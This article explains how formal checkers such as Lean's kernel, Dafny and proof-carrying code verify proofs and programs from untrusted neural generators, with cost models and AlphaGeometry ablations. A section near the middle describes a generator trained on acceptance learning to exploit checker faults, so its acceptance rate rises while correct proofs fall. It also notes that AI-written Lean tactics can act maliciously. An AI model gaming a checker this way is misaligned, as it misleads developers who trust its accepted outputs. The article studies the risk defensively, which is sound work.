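# Neural generators with formal checkers: machine-checked proofs and programs from untrusted AI

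## How a neural generator and a formal checker divide the work

Neural networks now write mathematical proofs and computer programs in large numbers, and inspecting a network does not show whether a particular proof or program is correct. One alternative is to check the output. The network, called the *generator*, writes its result in a formal language. A small conventional program, called the *checker*, tests that result against precise logical rules and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the generator's output. The *certificate* is the checkable object, usually a formal proof, that accompanies a claim or program.

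In *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this division of work to cryptographic protocols in which one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. They argue that if the checker is small and independent of the search, the search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. The check is the same whether a person, a conventional search program or a language model found the proof.

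Most of the checkers are older than the generators. A *proof assistant* is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and have a machine check them; Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are examples. Its *kernel* is the small core that checks every inference of a finished proof. Experts used Rocq to check the Four Color Theorem, and HOL Light and Isabelle to check the Kepler conjecture, with a great deal of labor, according to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly for *Mathlib*, its human-reviewed library of over two million lines of formal mathematics.

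### A theorem, from the claim to the kernel

Take the claim that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. It is trivial, so the whole process fits on a page. Somebody, or some model, first has to turn the English into a formal statement:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p
```

In Lean, `Prop` means "proposition" and `∧` means "and". The letter `h` names a proof of `p ∧ q`, which the theorem takes as given, and the part after the last colon is what must be proved. This formal statement is the *specification*. When an AI system translates a statement into this form, the step is called *autoformalization*. A statement this simple is easy to translate correctly, but in research mathematics the formal statement may differ from what people meant, and no kernel can detect that.

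Lean now displays what remains to be done:

```lean
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The course text *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* calls everything before the `⊢` sign the context, everything after it the conclusion, and the whole display the goal. In the workflow that Jiang and colleagues describe, the language model receives the goal as plain text and proposes a *tactic*, an instruction for building part of the proof. (Some systems instead write the entire proof at once.) A sensible first proposal is `apply And.intro`. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b", so Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones, first q and then p.

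Suppose the generator proposes `exact h.left` for the goal q. But `h.left` is a proof of p, and the theorem assumes nothing that would make p and q interchangeable. Lean rejects the step with an error message that gives the expression's actual and expected types. A search program can feed that message back to the generator for another try, or abandon the branch. The proposal `exact h.right` proves q, and `exact h.left` then proves the remaining goal p.

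Lean is just as strict about punctuation. In an exercise file on the same theorem, written for an older version of Lean, luxbock (2018) put the two halves in the wrong order and left out the parentheses around `and.left h`. Lean first reported a type mismatch caused by the missing parentheses, because it had taken the rule `and.left` alone as the argument where a proof of p belonged.

The three successful tactics are not themselves the proof. They are directions for constructing a *proof term*, which in this case is

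```lean
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Freer and Subramanian write this theorem in three styles, one of them a bare term and two of them tactic scripts, and all three yield the same term. That term is what the kernel checks. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains the principle: Lean treats every proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so to check a proof is to check that a term has the right type. (Programmers do something similar when a compiler refuses to put text where a number should go.) For `swap` the check runs as follows:

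1. `h` has type `p ∧ q`, by assumption.
2. `And.right h` therefore has type `q`, and `And.left h` has type `p`.
3. `And.intro`, given a proof of `q` and then a proof of `p`, yields a term of type `q ∧ p`.
4. The theorem announced exactly this type, so the kernel accepts.

Lean's elaborator, the large front end that translates what people and models write into the kernel's minimal language, rejected the mistaken proposal before it reached the kernel. If a bug in the elaborator had let the halves through in the wrong order, the kernel would have computed the type `p ∧ q`, compared it with `q ∧ p`, and rejected the proof. Because the kernel makes this second check, tactics and elaborators can be enormous and full of shortcuts without anyone having to vouch for the proofs they build. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta…*,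 compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business.

### A program that returns the largest element of a list

Programs can go through the same process, but there is one more object to keep apart. The *code* is what runs. The *specification* lays down what the code must do. The *proof* shows that this code meets this specification, and the checker relates the two only through it. Here are all three for a program that finds the largest number in a list, in the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

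```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines are the specification. The caller must supply a non-empty list. The *postcondition* guarantees that the result occurs in the list and that no element exceeds it. The assignments, the loop and the `if` are the code. The three `invariant` lines are part of the proof, and state that `m` remains the largest of the first `k` elements each time round the loop.

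Dafny is an *automated program verifier*. It turns the annotated code into logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about things such as integers and arrays. For `Largest`, the solver must prove that the invariants hold when the loop starts, with `k` equal to 1 and `m` equal to the first element; that each pass through the loop preserves them; and that when the loop ends, with `k` equal to the length of the list, "the largest of the first `k` elements" implies the postcondition. The solver proves all three without help, and Dafny accepts the program.

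If a generator writes `m := 0` instead of `m := a[0]`, a common beginner's mistake, a test on the list 3, 5 still passes because the loop finds the 5. On the list −3, −5, however, the program returns 0, which is not in the list. Dafny rejects this version without needing a test that exposes the mistake, because the solver cannot show that `m in a` holds when the loop starts.

A checker can reject correct code. Without its last invariant, the correct program still works, but Dafny rejects it because the solver can no longer derive the postcondition. A failed check therefore shows only that the proposal lacked an adequate proof, and a generator that writes correct code but inadequate proofs will score badly. An accepted program is only as good as its specification. Without the line `ensures m in a`, a program that returned a number far larger than anything in the list would pass.

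Researchers also set up their experiments this way, fixing the specification and having the model generate the rest. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives the model a description of a textbook algorithm, its formal specification and a function signature. The model has to return the implementation and the proof material, such as loop invariants, auxiliary lemmas or tactic scripts, and it may revise them in response to error messages.

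The same program in Lean would consist of a function, a theorem about it, and a proof term for the theorem. The usual proof is by induction on the length of the list. For a single element, the claim is immediate. For a longer list, the result is the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest. It is in the list because both candidates are, and nothing exceeds it because every element is either the first or among the rest. Dafny's solver finds most of this reasoning itself, whereas in Lean the generator has to supply it or find a tactic that will.

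Dafny is more convenient than Lean, but its users must trust more software. A Lean proof ends in a term that a small kernel can recheck from scratch. Dafny ordinarily has no such check, so its users rely on the translation into logical conditions and on the solver, both of which are large pieces of software. Generators benefit from the convenience. When Zhao and colleagues gave models the same algorithms with matching specifications, most of the models did best in Dafny. In Lean, they had to search for the right proof steps and sometimes invoked lemmas that do not exist. The two kinds of tool overlap, however. Isabelle's Sledgehammer component calls external automatic provers and then tries to rebuild what they found as a proof that Isabelle itself can check.

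### What has to be right, and what nobody inspects

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to be reliable. *Trust*, a guide for Lean users, lists its parts, drawing on a list by Mario Carneiro. For a proof that the user exports from Lean and checks separately, the base consists of the soundness of Lean's logic, the checking program, and the hardware and operating system it runs on. Tactics, however elaborate, are not in the base because they only produce terms that the kernel then checks. Proving a theorem about a program adds nothing to the base, but running the program does, because a proof about source code does not protect against a compiler that mistranslates it. The user then also relies on Lean's compiler, the C compiler behind it, and any hand-written replacements for Lean functions.

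Freer and Subramanian put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, short enough for a determined person to read. Kernels have still had faults, and other programmers have written independent ones so that users can compare results. Axioms are also part of the trusted base. According to Lean's reference manual, an ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard axioms, and a single command lists the axioms a theorem uses. The command also reveals any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author or a generator leave a gap in a proof and still compile the file. The specification is also part of the trusted base, and it is the only part that has to be judged by a person who knows what the theorem or program is for.

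The generator is not on the list. The kernel takes as input a term and the type it is supposed to have, so the network's weights, prompt and written reasoning play no part in the verdict. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to check. A day after the announcement, the organization that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof, without needing to know how Claude works.

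Checking a model's output is therefore different from understanding the model. An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow, which might make it possible to predict what the model will do on new inputs. A certificate covers only one theorem or program. Even if the kernel has accepted a generator's first thousand proofs, the next one needs its own check, and the earlier results do not show why the generator succeeded. Acceptance also does not cover everything the generator's files might do. Lean tactics are programs that can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them, so the Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in a sandbox and comparing the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the statement.

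Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, condensed much of this into four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of them about the network. He asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that formal statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

### What it would take to be competitive

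A system that checks everything would be safe but useless if it could do very little. Whether verifiable results can compete with unchecked neural output, while the network remains as opaque as before, is an empirical question that depends on three comparisons.

A comparison of capability gives two systems the same problems and counts how many each solves. One system may answer in ordinary prose or plain code, while the other must produce an accepted certificate. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. The comparison should also account for any help a system gets before it starts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Jiang and colleagues note, experts translated the problems into formal language before Google DeepMind's systems attempted them, which is help that a contestant writing prose does not need.

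The cost of checked and unchecked answers has to include more than computing time. For checked answers, it includes failed attempts, writing and reviewing specifications, and building missing groundwork. Freer and Subramanian report that a formal proof of de Finetti's theorem, a standard result in probability, took over 43,000 lines, mostly because Mathlib lacked the necessary measure theory. For unchecked answers, it includes the hours someone must spend reviewing an answer before relying on it, which are easy to leave out because they don't appear on the model's invoice. These costs are also changing fast. Taylor recalls that in February 2026, getting a language model to formalize a paper was far from trivial and produced very poor code. By November he was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model could follow.

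Coverage is the share of tasks that anyone can formally specify. A function that returns the largest element of a list is easy to specify. A compression library is harder but possible. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted one, zlib, from C to Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. A persuasive essay or a medical diagnosis has no agreed postcondition to prove. Coverage is incomplete even within mathematics. When OpenAI released 722 machine-written papers in October 2026, around 45% came with any Lean code, by Xena's count. That figure includes only what had been formalized by the day of release, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

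## Theory: what a successful check guarantees

### Soundness

Let V(S, π) be the checker's verdict on a statement S and a proposed proof π. The checker is *sound* if, for every S and every π, S is true whenever V(S, π) is "accept". "Every π" includes a careful mathematician's proof, a proof that a language model guessed on its ten-thousandth try, and a string of symbols designed to fool the checker. V has no input for the author, so acceptance means the same whoever wrote the proof.

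Other reasons for believing a proof depend on people. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk recall that twelve specialists refereed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the error in Kempe's 1879 proof of the Four Color Theorem went unnoticed for years.

Showing that a checker is sound requires an argument about its logic and another about its code. The argument about the logic is an induction. If every axiom is true, and every rule derives only true statements from true statements, then every line of a proof is true, including the theorem. The checker can therefore examine one step at a time. The argument about the code is that the program applies exactly these rules.

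Either argument can fail. Gordon recalls in *From LCF to HOL* that the first rules for definitions in HOL, the proof assistant he created, looked obviously correct but were unsound. A user could define a constant c to mean "this type has only one element" without fixing which type. That statement is true of some types and false of others, so c equaled both true and false, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Even a flawless implementation of those rules would have accepted false theorems. Extra conditions on definitions removed the problem.

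### Small checkers and portable proofs

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, one of the first proof checkers, in the 1960s. His later essay *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* compares an automatic theorem prover to a professor and a proof checker to a student. The professor does the harder work but may choose the topics, while the student has to understand whatever material is given.

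A proof assistant satisfies what Barendregt and Wiedijk named the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can check its proofs. The proof may be megabytes long, but the checking program only has to confirm that every step follows one of a few logical rules, so it can be short enough for a mathematician to inspect. Anyone who distrusts the original verdict can run a different checker on the same proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, explains that the checker's size matters because, if every tool needs another tool to verify it, the chain can end only with a tool simple enough to trust without another one.

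The rest of the trusted base can still be wrong, and de Bruijn saw no way to an absolute guarantee, although he thought computers were better than people at mechanical checking in every respect. He also did not think it would help much if a checker could verify itself, and compared this to a storyteller assuring us that the story is true, which we would rather hear from somebody else.

De Bruijn also anticipated machine-written proofs. Suppose a computer search outputs 24,103 as the number of solutions to a combinatorial problem. That output is not a proof; at most, someone could prove that if an ideal machine running this program prints 24,103, then the number is correct. De Bruijn suggests refining the search program so that it also writes an ordinary formal proof as it runs, and a checker can then test that proof. Perhaps nobody will read the proof, but anyone can inspect any detail of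 it.

Robin Milner adopted a different design because his first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972), ran out of memory. It stored complete proofs, and according to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022), the computer it ran on could address little more than a megabyte. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proof steps. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

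To keep this safe, Milner used ML, a programming language that he and his colleagues designed for the purpose. It has a type, `thm`, for theorems. The only ready-made values of this type are axioms, and the only operations that produce new ones are the rules of inference. One such operation takes the theorem "p and q" and returns the theorem "q". A search program may call these operations in any order, but it has no other way to make a `thm`. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the preface to the 1979 book on the system, which says this security holds "whatever complex procedures are defined", and that would include a neural network that proposes steps.

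HOL and Isabelle descend from LCF, while Rocq builds the full proof object that de Bruijn wanted. Paulson points out that an LCF-style system produces no certificate for a sceptic to check elsewhere, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. But it uses far less memory, because the steps of a long search are not kept. When the proof comes from an untrusted generator, de Bruijn's approach has the advantage of letting the recipient choose the checker.

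### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to programs from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe how an operating system can accept a binary from an untrusted source if a formal proof of its safety comes with it. A year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory in full. The process has four steps:

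1. The *consumer*, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The *producer* compiles the program, supplies the loop invariants, and derives from the code a logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The producer then proves this formula and attaches the proof.
3. The consumer derives the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
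4. If it does, the consumer runs the code at full speed, without further safety checks.

Because of the third step, the consumer does not need to know who sent the code. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula therefore calls tampering "either detected or harmless", and contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which identifies the author but cannot prevent a trusted author from making a mistake.

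"Harmless" means only that the program satisfies the policy. In Necula's main example, a hand-written assembly routine adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires it to follow another language's data layout in memory. His soundness theorem guarantees that a program with a valid proof reads only permitted memory, and that *if* it terminates, its final state satisfies the postcondition, which here is that the result is an integer. A routine that returned the wrong integer or ran forever could still pass. To rule these out, the consumer would have to add requirements for the correct sum and for termination to the policy.

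Necula estimates that a naive implementation of the proof checker's rules takes a couple of pages of code. In a second experiment, he and Lee wrote packet filters, small programs inside an operating system that decide which network messages an application receives. The usual safe method was to write the filters in a restricted language and interpret them. Their hand-tuned machine code with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent interpreted filters under the same safety policy. Requiring a proof therefore let the consumer run code that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

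Necula lacked a good producer. He found his proofs with a very simple theorem prover and doubted that this approach would scale to programs of realistic size. He hoped for compilers that would generate a proof alongside the machine code. A language model could now take the producer's role without any change on the consumer's side.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

One multiplication is enough to verify that 239 × 4,649 = 1,111,111. Finding these factors by dividing 1,111,111 by each prime in turn takes 52 divisions, because 239 is the 52nd prime.

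Complexity theory makes this contrast precise with the class *NP*. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a checker with the following properties:

- For every instance whose answer is yes, there is a certificate that the checker accepts, and its length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the instance.
- For an instance whose answer is no, the checker accepts no certificate at all.
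- The checker's running time is also at most a polynomial in the length of the instance.

The second property is soundness again. The question "Does 1,111,111 have a factor between 1 and itself?" fits the definition, with the factor as certificate. The question "Does S have a proof of at most n symbols?" also fits, with the proof as certificate, provided that n counts toward the length of the question. For n = 100 and an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings to search, while a checker reads only one.

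Membership in NP does not prove that finding a certificate is hard, since a clever method might avoid the search. Accordingly, Necula writes that proof checking is "believed to be much easier than proof generation". The definition also covers only questions with short certificates, and a short mathematical theorem is not guaranteed to have a short proof.

Early measurements suggested that formalizing ordinary mathematics lengthens it by a manageable factor. Barendregt and Wiedijk report that a formalization is about four times as long as the typeset source of the informal text. *A Survey of the Project Automath* (de Bruijn, 1980) gives a factor of 10 or 20, for a different system and a different way of counting. De Bruijn thought it more important that the factor stayed constant, because if it grew from chapter to chapter, checking a long book would become hopeless. His group tested this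 by translating a whole textbook, Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, line by line.

Those figures depend on leaving out small steps. De Bruijn estimates that texts would be hundreds of times longer if authors had to record every application of every rule. Automath's checker therefore filled in many of these steps automatically. In principle it could always decide whether a line was correct by fully expanding both sides of an equation, but even in short texts this could take a prohibitive amount of work. When the checker encountered such a computation, it could prompt the writer to confirm it, and usually the writer had made a mistake. A certificate needs enough detail to be checked quickly, but that detail makes it longer.

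### True statements without proofs

Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that provability is undecidable, but whether something is a proof of a given statement is decidable. A checker can therefore always determine whether a finished proof is correct, even though no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

Some true statements have no proof. In the form that Jiang and colleagues give, Gödel's theorem says that any consistent theory that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. A version for sound systems follows from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P ever halts on x. Suppose a sound system contained a proof of "P never halts on x" whenever that was true. Then a program could decide whether P halts on x by running P while checking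 every possible string of symbols as a proof, because eventually either P would halt or a proof would turn up. Since that is impossible, some program runs forever on some input although the system contains no proof that it does. Adding the missing statement as an axiom settles that case, but the same argument then applies to the larger system.

A similar argument shows how long proofs can be. Suppose a program took any statement, provable or not, and always returned a number such that the statement, if provable, had a proof no longer than that number. Checking every string up to that length would then decide provability, which no program can do, so no such program exists. It follows that for any computable function of a statement's length, however fast it grows, some provable statement's shortest proof is longer than the function allows.

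These results affect how to interpret failure. If a generator has produced nothing acceptable after a million tries, the statement may be false, true but unprovable from the axioms, or provable only at enormous length, or the generator may be poor. In some areas, such as elementary geometry, which Alfred Tarski showed to be decidable, a program can settle every question given enough time. Elsewhere, a human mathematician working from the same axioms faces the same limits. A system that writes unchecked prose can assert an unprovable truth, but its reader would have no proof of it.

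### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

*Rice's theorem* extends undecidability to nearly everything one might want to know about software. It covers properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it returns 0 for every input. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and returns 0. Q returns 0 for every input if P halts on x, and otherwise never returns. A procedure that could decide the property for every Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

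The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides the property for every program. It still allows a proof about one particular program, and a checker that takes a program and a proof and tests whether the proof establishes the property. Such a checker can always finish, but it rejects some correct programs, including some for which no proof exists in the system.

This burden can be heavy for somebody who has to verify an existing program, but a generator can choose which program to write. Necula observes that a producer may alter code to make the proof easier. For instance, if it inserts a bounds check before an array access, it is easy to prove that the program never reads outside the array. Run-time checks also make it possible to use code that nobody can prove correct. For example, a program can give a copy of a list to a fast, unverified sorting routine that is isolated from the rest of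 memory and has a time limit. The program then tests whether the result is in order and has the same elements as the original. If not, it sorts the list with a slow routine that has been proved correct. The whole program is provably correct, whatever the fast routine does.

A user usually needs some program that does the job, and seldom needs a particular one that is hard or impossible to prove correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether provably correct programs are fast enough and whether a generator can find them.

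### The cost of one accepted output

Let each try cost g to generate and c to check, and let it succeed with probability p, independently of the other tries. Call the expected number of tries N. The first try always takes place, and with probability 1 − p the search is then back where it started, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of one accepted output is therefore

(g + c)/p.

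With g = $0.02, c = $0.001 and p = 2%, an accepted result costs an average of $0.021/0.02 = $1.05, of which checking accounts for five cents. The generator fails 49 times out of 50, and it is affordable only because checking is cheap. If an expert had to review each try for $5 instead, the same result would cost $251.

The $1.05 is an average. A buyer who pays for 50 tries gets at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Raising this to 99% takes 228 tries, which cost $4.79.

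Independence with a constant p is a strong assumption. Suppose the same generator succeeds with probability 3.9% on half the problems and 0.1% on the other half. The average is still 2%, but an accepted output costs $0.54 on the easier half and $21 on the harder half. If the statement is false and the checker is sound, p is zero and the search never ends, so every real system needs a budget at which it gives up. The formula also leaves out the cost of specifications, which people pay once per problem, and of libraries, which they pay once per field.

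### The share of accepted outputs that are correct

So far acceptance has meant correctness. Now suppose the checker accepts every good output but also wrongly accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. Here p is the share of outputs that are good. Out of all outputs, a share p is good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and accepted. The correct share of what the user receives is

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

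Among a million outputs with p = 0.001, 1,000 are correct. A checker with f = 0.01 rejects 99% of the incorrect ones but accepts the other 9,990, so only about 9% of the outputs it accepts are correct. With f = 0.000001, it accepts about one incorrect output, and 99.9% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

| Share of outputs that are good (p) | Correct among accepted, f = 0.01 | Correct among accepted, f = 0.000001 |
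|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 2% | 67% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 50% |

A checker that is wrong once in a hundred cases is good enough if the generator is usually right, but if the generator is usually wrong, f has to be much smaller than p. The cost formula makes quick checking attractive precisely when p is low, so a scheme that relies on huge numbers of tries needs a checker with almost no false acceptances. Formal checkers could plausibly meet this requirement, whereas a human referee or a second language model would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

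The value of f depends on which outputs count as bad. If a bad output is one that does not prove the formal statement, f reflects faults in the checker, which are rare but have occurred. If a bad output is one that does not deliver what people wanted, f also includes every valid proof of a badly chosen statement. Paulson considers wrong definitions and statements the most important worry that remains after a full check. He recommends legible proofs partly because a reader may notice that the steps do not follow the expected reasoning.

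### What happens when the generator learns from the checker

A conventional checker wrongly accepts a fixed set of bad proposals and rejects all other bad ones, so its errors are not random. Because the fraction f measures how often a given generator produces a proposal in that set, f can differ between generators that use the same checker.

Developers commonly train a generator on outputs that a checker has accepted. Suppose that initially p = 0.001 and f = 0.000001, and that training makes every kind of accepted output 500 times as common. Good outputs rise to 50% of the total and wrongly accepted ones to about 0.05%. Since only half of all outputs are now bad, f has risen a thousandfold to 0.001, although the checker has not changed. The correct share of accepted outputs is still 99.9%, because both kinds of accepted output grew by the same factor.

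The acceptance rate and the share of correct proofs need not rise together. A trick that exploits a fault in the checker may work on every problem, whereas each valid proof is different, so the trick may be easier to learn. On problems that the generator cannot solve correctly, only the trick earns a reward. The share of correct proofs then falls as training continues, while the acceptance rate, which developers watch, keeps rising.

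Selection has a similar effect without any training. A false statement has no correct proof, so any accepted output is wrong. With f = 0.000001 and independent tries, a million attempts at a false statement have a 63% chance of producing an accepted "proof". By the cost formula, with f in place of p, the expected cost of one is $21,000 at the rates above, which is very little to spend on a famous conjecture, though a lot for a classroom exercise.

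A perfectly sound checker has no faults to exploit, so f is zero and neither training nor persistence can raise it. The danger comes from faults too obscure to matter when only honest people used the system. Paulson discusses a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the software displays formulas. He writes that guarding against this would mean engineering the proof assistant against an imagined attacker, which "smacks of paranoia". The precaution is easier to justify for a generator trained for months with acceptance as the reward. A second checker, written independently and never used in training or selection, helps for the reason de Bruijn gave about storytellers: the generator has had no chance to learn that checker's faults, and a false proof must get past both.

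## How the mathematical systems were built, and what their ablations show

An accepted proof takes (g + c)/p resources on average, so developers can reduce the total by using fewer resources per attempt or by making each attempt more likely to succeed. They have improved the networks, searched more, and used the checker earlier, when it can filter training data, reward good attempts, and return error messages on unfinished proofs. Most of the evidence on what each part contributes comes from *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove or weaken one part of a system and measure its performance again.

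The basic design dates from 2020, when Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built GPT-f at OpenAI. It combined a language model with a search program for Metamath, a minimal proof language. The model proposed steps, the search program tried them, and a proof counted only after Metamath's verifier had checked it from beginning to end. Jiang and colleagues report that Metamath's main library accepted 23 of these proofs because they were shorter than its existing proofs of the same theorems.

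### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, explain that they used a narrower language made for geometry because Lean still lacked much of the groundwork for olympiad geometry. The language can express 75% of the geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000, excluding combinatorial geometry. They turned those problems into a test set of 30.

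A *symbolic engine*, a conventional program with no neural part, does all the deduction. One half of it applies fixed rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The other half uses algebra, writing equalities between angles, distances or ratios as linear equations and solving them together. For instance, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it deduces that b = d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. The two halves take turns until neither finds anything new, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

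The engine can only reason about points already in the diagram. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. With only the three corners, the engine can't finish the proof. If we add D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides, so their angles match too, and the engine can finish. D is called an *auxiliary point*. We could add infinitely many points to a diagram, and AlphaGeometry uses a neural network to choose which to add.

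Hardly any human proofs existed in this language, so Trinh and colleagues manufactured the training data:

1. A program builds nearly a billion random diagrams, adding one object at a time so that the premises cannot contradict each other.
2. The symbolic engine deduces everything it can about each diagram.
3. For each conclusion, a *traceback* algorithm works backward to find the premises and intermediate steps that the conclusion needed.
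4. The program compares the points in those premises with the points needed to state the conclusion. If the conclusion is that HA is perpendicular to BC, but the proof also uses points D and E, the program moves D and E out of the problem and into the solution.

The fourth step turns a random diagram into an example that teaches the use of auxiliary points, because the problem does not mention D and E and the solution begins by constructing them. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used auxiliary points. None of the theorems was a problem from the test set.

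They trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, on all the proofs and then again on the 9 million. The engine tries each problem first. If it fails, the model proposes a point and the engine runs again with the larger diagram, for up to 16 rounds. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions at any time. A useless point wastes computing time, but it cannot add a false step to the proof, because the model makes no deductions.

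Trinh and colleagues then measured how far the engine gets with different sources of auxiliary points:

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Full engine, points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, model trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the second round of training | 23 |
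| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems, and adding the network raised the total to 25. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 when it had to write complete proofs in prose. Training on pure deduction helped the network propose points, presumably because it learned what the engine could do by itself. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with far less search, whether it used 8 sequences instead of 512 or two rounds instead of 16. It also solved 21 with a fifth of the training data.

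AlphaGeometry's engine is both solver and checker, and it is much more complicated than Lean's kernel. It also relies on numerical checks of the diagram, for example to confirm that three points do not lie on one line. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong and therefore credits it with 24.

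### Geometry without a network

The hand-written heuristics in the table are the fairest comparison for the network, and they solve seven fewer problems. Trinh and colleagues gave them a comparable amount of computing, with 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. But these heuristics were fixed templates from earlier work, and other researchers soon did better without a network.

One approach revived Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a fully symbolic system around it that solved 21 problems, just four fewer than AlphaGeometry's announced 25. When they added Wu's method to AlphaGeometry, the total rose to 27.

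Duan and colleagues tried a cruder method, letting a program add auxiliary points at random, and it solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. For example, let H be the point where the three altitudes of a triangle ABC meet. The midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo treats it as a candidate auxiliary point. HAGeo uses the coordinates only to find such points, and the engine still has to prove whatever follows from them.

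Duan and colleagues also rewrote the engine, so this is not a clean ablation of AlphaGeometry. On the same machine, their version took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, against 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's, so it could test about 24 constructions in the time the old engine needed for one. In the cost formula, a random point has a lower p than a network's suggestion, but g is close to zero and c has fallen by a factor of 24. That was enough on these 30 problems, but it may not be on harder ones that need several well-chosen points at once. Duan and colleagues consider the test set too small and rather easy; its average difficulty is 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7.

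Networks now need less training data too. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid system whose model trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems. It solved 22 of the 30, one more than AlphaGeometry did when trained on 20 million. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, general models that were only prompted, added little to the engine, much as GPT-4 had in 2024. Both models were already old when they were compared.

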